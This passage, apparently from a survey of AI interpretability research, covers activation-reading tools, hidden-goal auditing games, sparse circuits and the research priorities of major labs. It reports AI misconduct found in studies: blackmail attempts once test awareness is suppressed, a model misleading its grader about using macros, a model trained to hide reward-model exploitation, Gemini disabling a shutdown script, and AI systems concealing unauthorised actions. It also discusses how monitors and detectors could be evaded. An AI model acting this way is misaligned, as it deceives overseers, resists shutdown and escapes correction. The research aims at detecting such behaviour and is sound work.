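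While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", and later "survival" and "shutdown". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words such as "simulation", the share of responses in which Sonnet wrote that the scene was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Sonnet still refused in the large majority of cases, giving ethical reasons, so recognising the test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

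Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same suspicion in Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders. They took 50 random positions from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives most of these results:

| Material | Responses counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
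| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Opus never wrote that it suspected anything. The two coding sessions were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 per cent in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Opus never expressed any suspicion in its own words.

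These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule, which treats a response as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of responses would count as aware. A rate of 26 per cent could arise if only 0.6 per cent of descriptions mentioned a test. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

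As expected, the rate rose when the researchers pushed Opus's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed the other way. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it. Results from the Jacobian lens partly agree. Gurnee and colleagues scored how strongly the words "fictional" and "simulation" appeared at each position. In 85 per cent of cases, a position the autoencoder had flagged scored higher than one it had not.

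However, the method misses suspicion even when the model states it outright. In the blackmail test, Opus expressed suspicion in its own writing more often than the descriptions did. The descriptions gave no sign of suspicion even right next to a sentence in which Opus wrote that it suspected a test. A low rate of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

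The descriptions have also pointed to reasoning about grading that appeared nowhere in a model's written output. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model treated this line as a way to mislead the grader.

### Searching for a planted goal

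In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden goal and another group tries to find it, so the second group's conclusions can be checked against a known answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

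Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. So the game showed that access to the weights and training data helps, but not how much of the success was due to interpretability.

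Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a later experiment by Bricken and colleagues that raised doubts about the role of interpretability. AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The features may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

For the 2026 version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on general text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the altered model and request descriptions of its activations. To succeed, Sonnet had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. In a typical successful attempt, Sonnet got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, requested descriptions of the activations throughout the answer, and found phrases in them such as "known reward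 model biases".

Anthropic reports that auditors using natural language autoencoders found the hidden goal 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. At these rates, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 72 to 80 per cent of the time with the autoencoders, and at most 26 per cent of the time without them. But every attempt produces a report, and in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten reports, if any, were correct.

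The verbalizer also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. When it named the Oxford study, it may have been drawing partly on those weights and not only on the activation it was given. The researchers think the training brought out knowledge the model already had. This is useful to an auditor, who can copy the suspect model in the same way, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the goal could be read from the activations.

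The choice of layer mattered too. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through produced text that often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Someone looking for an unknown goal would have no earlier work to guide the choice and might have to train autoencoders at several layers.

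When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, ordinary searching worked well and the autoencoders added nothing. The autoencoders also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found. They mainly helped auditors connect a habit to the motive behind it.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on the same altered model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even at the start of the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a model without the planted goal. But the researchers knew which two words to count, and an auditor who did not would have to pick them out from a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

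The lens also showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, at the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests. But these words were already prominent after the model was trained on documents describing such cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. The words may therefore partly reflect the documents it was trained on, and not only what it tends to do.

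### Goals that nobody planted

The goal in the auditing game was unusually easy to put into words, because the game's designers had written documents that named it, explained it and listed its consequences. A goal that arises by accident may have no such documents describing it. For example, a model might learn to prefer answers whose mistakes are hard for graders to notice, without representing this preference as a concept. Neither version of the game tests whether auditors could find a preference like that.

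In experiments, Sonnet kept writing Spanish when the J-space pointed to French, because it can continue a text without using that part of its activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might likewise become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space.

The form of the readout is also a limitation. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate, so one containing "user", "grader" and "deceive" doesn't show who is deceiving whom. The autoencoders can produce full sentences, but a model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that the model can't describe but other methods can detect.

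The two methods sometimes disagree, as they did about the user who mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before that word, but the lens showed nothing specifically Russian there. Gurnee and colleagues had an AI auditor assess claims about this case, with up to ten points for each claim. The auditor averaged 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder, but the answers counted as correct came from the autoencoder study. The faulty training examples suggest the descriptions were right and the lens missed something. Without such outside evidence, an auditor would not know which method to trust.

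### Size, cost, coverage and remainder

Anthropic has not disclosed the sizes of the Claude models in these studies. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement stage of the autoencoder's training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 16 H100 chips one and a half days, or 576 chip-hours, which costs about $1,700 at an assumed $3 an hour. The autoencoder is slow to use because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens, which is roughly the practical limit. The Jacobian lens takes much less compute, since it needs one pre-computed table per layer and no training.

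The autoencoders for Claude models explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in one layer's activations, but their descriptions include invented details. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance, yet swapping its contents changed most answers to two-step questions. In the 2026 auditing game, auditors who had autoencoders but no training data found the planted goal in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts.

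Neither method explains how the network calculates these internal states, or captures what cannot easily be put into words. The auditor also missed the planted goal in 85 to 88 per cent of attempts, and these results do not show whether an auditor could find a harmful goal that nobody had planted.

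## Training networks to be easier to take apart

The methods described so far all try to untangle a network after it has been trained. Researchers can also train a network to be less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero.

A weight of zero means two parts of the network have no connection. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron takes input from every number in the residual stream, which in most of these models would be 2,048 incoming connections. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in the sparse models has only a few dozen connections. This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons or to form polysemantic ones. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast,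 does not change the model's own connections.

Training starts with a dense network. After each step, the program keeps the largest weights in every table and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough. The models trained only on Python code written by other OpenAI models.

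### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one task, the model must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, so `print('hello` needs a single quote and `print("hello` needs a double one.

For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, where the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86 per cent. A node is a single neuron, or a single number that a layer reads or writes, so it is a much smaller unit than the whole attention heads in the "Mary" and "John" circuit.

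The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. The opening quote writes to the residual stream, using one number in the stream for single quotes and another for double quotes.
2. In the first block of neurons, a "quote detector" neuron is positive for both kinds of quote. A "quote type" neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the type to the end of the text.
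4. A positive value there raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

With invented activations and a query of 1, the head's calculation for `print('hello` looks like this:

| Token | Quote detector (key) | Share of attention | Quote type (value) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| `('` | 4 | 96% | −2 | −1.93 |
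| `hello` | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The total is −1.93, so the model predicts a single quote. For a double quote, the value would be +2 and the total +1.93.

The description is slightly simplified because the query is not exactly constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value for all kinds of code, the loss rose by less than a fifth as much as when they deleted the head's output.

### Sufficient and necessary

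To show that a circuit is sufficient, the researchers froze every node outside it at that node's average activation over the training data. The quotation mark circuit still did its task almost perfectly. To show that circuits are necessary, they froze only the nodes in the circuit, and performance collapsed.

The sufficiency test is stricter than the one for the "Mary" and "John" circuit in GPT-2 small, which left all the neurons running. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a harder test called causal scrubbing. The experimenter replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts instead of averages, and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. If the explanation is right, neither change should matter.

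A circuit for nested lists provides a different kind of evidence, because researchers used it to predict mistakes that nobody had seen. The model's task is to close a list with either one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens without another open bracket, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly close only one.

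The complete model did make this mistake on long lists. It also closed two brackets on a flat list when the researchers put a comment containing extra open brackets before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the researchers had learned something about ordinary models too by studying the sparse circuit.

However, the bracket circuit is more complicated than its diagram. The researchers left out 59 components that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. The omitted components have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network.

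### Circuits that the model does not use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiments with sparse models he trained on children's stories. As OpenAI had found, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks.

But the search for the smallest circuit could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. If there are enough components to delete, the search can apparently build a new mechanism from the ones that remain.

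Even circuits for real tasks sometimes worked differently from the model. In one case, an attention head in the full model attended strongly to the person's name, but in the extracted circuit it attended equally to every word. Drori also searched for circuits using sentences about a man and a woman, where the right pronoun refers to the first person. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model chose the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time.

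Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. He thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, but with them even matching a name to a pronoun took around 100 nodes. He faults the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. His criticism doesn't much affect the bracket circuit, because predictions based on it held in the complete model. It matters more for the average circuit sizes that OpenAI reports for its 20 tasks, since they depend on the search alone.

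Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights without choosing a task to study. A language model wrote short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to work on new text.

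| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but 85 per cent of the remaining weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules could not express, because the rules refer only to nearby tokens, not meaning. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

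A neuron's label can leave out a lot of detail. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mostly to numbers, but its nine incoming weights include separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### The price of smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predict code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. They also found that the design and training of a model affect its ability and its circuits in different ways:

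| Change | Ability to predict code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
| More training text | better | usually larger |

The second row is the encouraging one because, if the trend continued, larger models could be both more capable and easier to understand. A wider model can spread the same number of connections across more neurons, so each neuron needs fewer.

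Sparse models are expensive because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of equal ability.

Hardware is part of the reason, because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap, but they argue that even purpose-built chips could not close it, because sending each weight to its own destination takes extra wiring. They think sparse models of this kind will probably never match the strongest dense ones.

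Developers can train networks to be easier to interpret, but so far only small ones, and the method is too expensive for commercial products. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. The researchers hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to use the circuits they find as a guide to what to look for in stronger models.

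In a comment on Leo Gao's forum post about the paper, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Bridges to a dense model

Since the strongest models will remain dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with a "bridge" before each attention step and each block of neurons. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, a calculation could start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other, and the result had to match the dense model's prediction.

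In the first test, the researchers gave both four-layer models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal to its value for a single quote, used the bridge to translate the change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

The second test used a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon. It worked the same way, but the effect was weaker.

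These tests suggest that the sparse model can help locate the dense model's representation of the type of quote, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they chose both signals by hand. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it may have some of the same weaknesses. The researchers suggest that a bridge for a narrow subject, such as deception or refusals, might be practical even for a leading model, but they have not tried this.

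### Making existing models sparser

Other groups have tried to reduce this drawback by starting with a trained model. Deleting its smaller weights does not seem to be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) did this to an image classifier, and the resulting circuits had fewer weights only because the whole network did. They were no smaller as a share of the remaining weights.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead replaced each table of weights with the product of two sparse tables. They did this for all 48 tables in the layers of GPT-2 small and then adjusted the remaining weights. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), but needed less than 1 per cent as much training text. On two of four tasks, deleting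 the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, so those circuits were not necessary. In the largest model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one table.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained the attention heads of OLMo-7B, a complete model with 7 billion parameters, to attend to fewer tokens. They left the weights dense. Only 0.44 per cent of the links between tokens remained active, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across several tasks on OLMo and GPT-2, circuits needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

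The extra training also helps with attribution graphs, which don't explain why an attention head attends where it does. When the original GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is", more than 40 heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small". After the extra training, five heads did. But the training also changes how the model works, so the simpler circuit explains the new model and not necessarily the original.

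Another option is to limit the neurons' activity instead of their connections. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only the most active neurons in each layer have any effect. Most of its neurons have one clear meaning. The restriction makes the model less capable, but making the layers moderately wider can offset the loss.

### Size, cost, coverage and remainder

OpenAI's sparse models have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, and the researchers spent about one working day on each circuit they explained by hand.

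They explained the circuits for three of 20 deliberately simple tasks this way. The best of these circuits does its task almost perfectly with 12 nodes and nine connections. In a sample of nonzero weights from across the whole model, about 15 per cent have a short rule that reliably describes when they matter.

The other 85 per cent have no such rule. The researchers could only partly explain the circuit that tracks a variable's type, and they doubt that anyone could trace it or the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in these small models.

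## What the best-funded research teams concluded

Unlike most interpretability researchers, those at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the weights of leading models, teams of specialists, and enough chips to train very large dictionaries. Both groups once aimed to explain neural networks completely. DeepMind gave this up as its main aim in 2025, and Anthropic's priorities shifted in a similar direction over the following year.

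A team might stop pursuing full understanding because it thinks the goal is impossible, because it expects to reach it too late, or because partial understanding is enough for the work it wants to do. Most of the experiments behind these decisions tested whether particular tools were useful, so they provide little evidence about whether full understanding is possible in principle.

### Detecting harmful requests

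DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but it couldn't check whether they had found the concepts a model uses because it had no list of those concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a practical test instead. If the autoencoders' features were close to the model's own concepts, they should help with a task that people care about for other reasons, and work at least about as well as simpler tools.

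The task was to recognise prompts in which the user wants to cause harm. The simpler tool was a linear probe, which gives an activation x the score

s = w · x + b

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. This probe uses every number in the residual stream. The competing probes used only one feature, or a few, from an autoencoder's dictionary. The researchers expected these to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few inputs has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

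They tested both kinds on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The 4,046 training examples combined dangerous requests from the HarmBench collection with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. The researchers disguised some of the dangerous requests with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get round a model's refusals, such as by telling it to play a character. They also made some requests harmless by keeping the wording but asking only how many words the text contained. A probe that reacted only to alarming words would get these wrong. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that had not appeared in training.

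The linear probe scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time, even on unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the probe.

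Some of the relevant information was missing from the dictionary. When the researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the residual stream, the score on familiar prompts fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 4.8 points, or by 3.9 with the autoencoder retrained on chat. After the 4.8-point drop, the probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, up from about one in 1,000.

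The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked" by promising results for autoencoders, which disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

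The linear probe finds one direction useful for detecting harm, but that direction may mix many concepts, so it doesn't explain how Gemma recognises harm. The probe also depends on examples that somebody has already labelled. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the dictionary did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail this test. Alternatively, it may be such a combination, and the dictionary may have missed or distorted some of those concepts. In either case, the linear probe is the better choice for a developer who wants to block harmful requests.

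Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone was enough reason to change direction. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, including with steering, and DeepMind's team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

### Five hundred concepts at a time

One of those groups, at Stanford, compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025, *AxBench*). They tested the methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of a public set of autoencoder features.

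For each concept, the methods that needed training data received 144 labelled examples. At the stated price of less than $0.00006 per example, this cost less than one cent. The simplest of these methods is the difference in means:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average on texts without it)

Multiplying an activation by w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model towards it. The detection test included texts that use a word in a different sense from the concept's, such as "bank" for the side of a river when the concept is a financial bank.

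For steering, another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, answered the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score 0 if it ignored the user's question.

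Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. Methods such as the difference in means were best at detection. The autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from their own labels.

Poor selection and labelling of features seem to explain part of this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and the autoencoders then steered almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning. So the autoencoders contained useful directions that their original labels had not identified. But finding those directions took labelled examples, and autoencoders had been attractive mainly because they don't need any.

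In AxBench, prompting steered models better than dictionaries did, which is a good reason to try a prompt before training a dictionary. But prompting reveals nothing about the network's interior, and AxBench doesn't test whether a dictionary helps anyone understand the model.

### DeepMind changes its aim

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead pick problems that matter for the safety of future AI and try the simplest methods first. It would check its progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal.

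The team thinks it lost time in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction error. It found ways to lower the error but couldn't say what a lower error meant, or how low it would have to be for the dictionary to be useful. Experiments like the one on harmful intent were much more informative.

A main example of pragmatic interpretability comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 per cent, because Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from Sonnet's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Steering with features from autoencoders worked no better than this simpler method. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to argue for tying research to tasks like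 this one.

The researchers at Anthropic could repair their test without knowing how Sonnet recognises a test, but they did need to know which concepts were in the direction they subtracted. If it also included concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues mention this possibility but don't think it happened here.

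In another example, DeepMind's team investigated a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, Gemini always complied. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

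Nanda, Engels and colleagues think networks have some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also affect performance. In their view, interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest, which they are willing to leave unexplained. They can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time and investment, and they want some researchers to continue it. On whether they are just giving up, they write, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". They add that they don't think near-complete reverse engineering is necessary for advanced AI to go well.

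### Anthropic's target for 2027

Anthropic had been more optimistic. In April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the aim to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent breakthroughs had convinced him this had a real chance of success.

The essay also sets a nearer goal, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more research, and for export controls on chips that might give the United States a lead of one or two years, part of which it could spend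 on interpretability.

A scan could detect most problems and still fall far short of full understanding, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan without knowing how the patient does arithmetic. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of the concepts in its models. He said it had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Of a billion concepts, 30 million would be about 3 per cent, or just over 1 per cent if one leaves out the dead features in Sonnet's largest dictionary.

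The auditing games are the closest thing to a test of the 2027 goal. AI auditors usually missed the planted goal when they didn't have the training data, even with natural language autoencoders, so detection was far from reliable. Searching the training data made the planted goal much easier to find, and Anthropic can do this with its own data.

### Anthropic changes direction too

Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially shifted its priorities over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. It now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

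Anthropic wants to improve methods that examine a model's activations directly, including natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, partly because models' written reasoning may reveal less of what they are thinking. Safety researchers have relied on this reasoning to catch problems, but they have less to read when a model can solve hard problems without writing out its steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

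This also weakens one of DeepMind's arguments from a year earlier. The team had found reading a model's reasoning "remarkably convenient and powerful", and used it to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. If Gemini had reached the same decision without writing anything down, the researchers would have needed another way to form their hypothesis. They could still have tried different prompts, but with less idea of what to try.

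Lindsey also points to actual cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. They usually need a quick answer about one incident, and a complete map of the model could give them that only if it already existed.

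These reasons are about urgency, and they would apply even if full decomposition were certain to work eventually. Anthropic still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but less of it depends on splitting a network into all its parts. The team hopes to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, and it has begun to describe models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

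### The case for the ambitious aim

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse autoencoders and sparse circuits, disagrees with the move away from full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he says is his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's team, he gives two main reasons to keep pursuing it.

Gao first argues that some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone. A scheming model and a harmless one may give the same answers. He compares relying on behaviour to fixing a program by printing a few of its values, which takes many experiments and can mislead. A debugger shows far more at once and often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed.

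Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Someone who only knows that subtracting a direction improved Sonnet 4.5's results on a test can't tell whether the same subtraction will work on its successors.

Gao thinks there are good ways to measure the success of ambitious interpretability, though critics complain that it has no clear measure. For example, researchers could replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. This is much stricter than asking whether a label sounds right. By his account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests available, so even the best methods are still far from a full explanation. Researchers therefore use weaker tests for now, and he wants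 the field to give more credit to work that passes harder ones.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the "Mary" and "John" circuit with those in OpenAI's sparse models. The heads in the older circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while the newer circuits use about six channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He concedes the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI trained new models to be interpretable rather than explaining an existing one. He hopes researchers can build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use what they learn to build an interpretable GPT-2.

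A reader of DeepMind's announcement also objects that nobody can predict which research will lead to the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its later uses. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that this may be right and report disagreement within their own team. But they think interpretability already attracts more curiosity-driven research than it needs, and suggest checking after about two weeks whether a new line of work is making progress.

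### Impossible, too slow or unnecessary

Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic bases its decision on a claim that full understanding is impossible, though Gao allows that it might be. The best argument for this view in the exchange comes from a commenter on his essay, who points out that AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no human mind could hold all of it. Even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, and components such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small make that hard. The commenter adds that if Gao would settle for answers merely more reliable than those of simpler methods, it's unclear why his approach should count as ambitious rather than pragmatic. The experiments with probes don't settle whether full understanding is possible, because they show the weakness of one method and a different method might do better.

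Whether full understanding would come too late depends on how fast both AI and interpretability advance. Amodei's dates imply that very powerful AI will arrive at least three years before a reliable scan, which is an easier goal than full understanding. DeepMind's team also cites the possibility that advanced AI will arrive fairly soon. If AI development slowed, or if AI systems took over much of the interpretability work, full understanding could become the better investment even without any new discovery about neural networks.

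Partial understanding is enough for some tasks. A linear probe detected harmful intent, and a single direction helped to repair a test that Sonnet had learned to recognise. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda, it might be enough more generally to identify 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using, 90 per cent of the time. Taken literally, that is 81 per cent, so about one concept in five would go unnoticed. Wiblin adds that other techniques would have to fill the gaps.

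The missing fifth matters more if the model is concealing something. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only models that think "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. Another commenter on Gao's essay worries that training a model to satisfy a partial detector gives it an incentive to disguise what the detector looks for. Labelled examples are also harder to obtain for hidden goals than for harmful requests. The linear probe for harmful intent learned from thousands of examples, whereas the hidden goals available for training a detector were mostly planted by researchers.

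## Limits that more resources would not remove

DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction mainly because of timing and usefulness. Other researchers argue that some limits would remain however much time, money and computing power a team had. Some of their arguments would rule out much more than others, and several apply only to complete or guaranteed explanations.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

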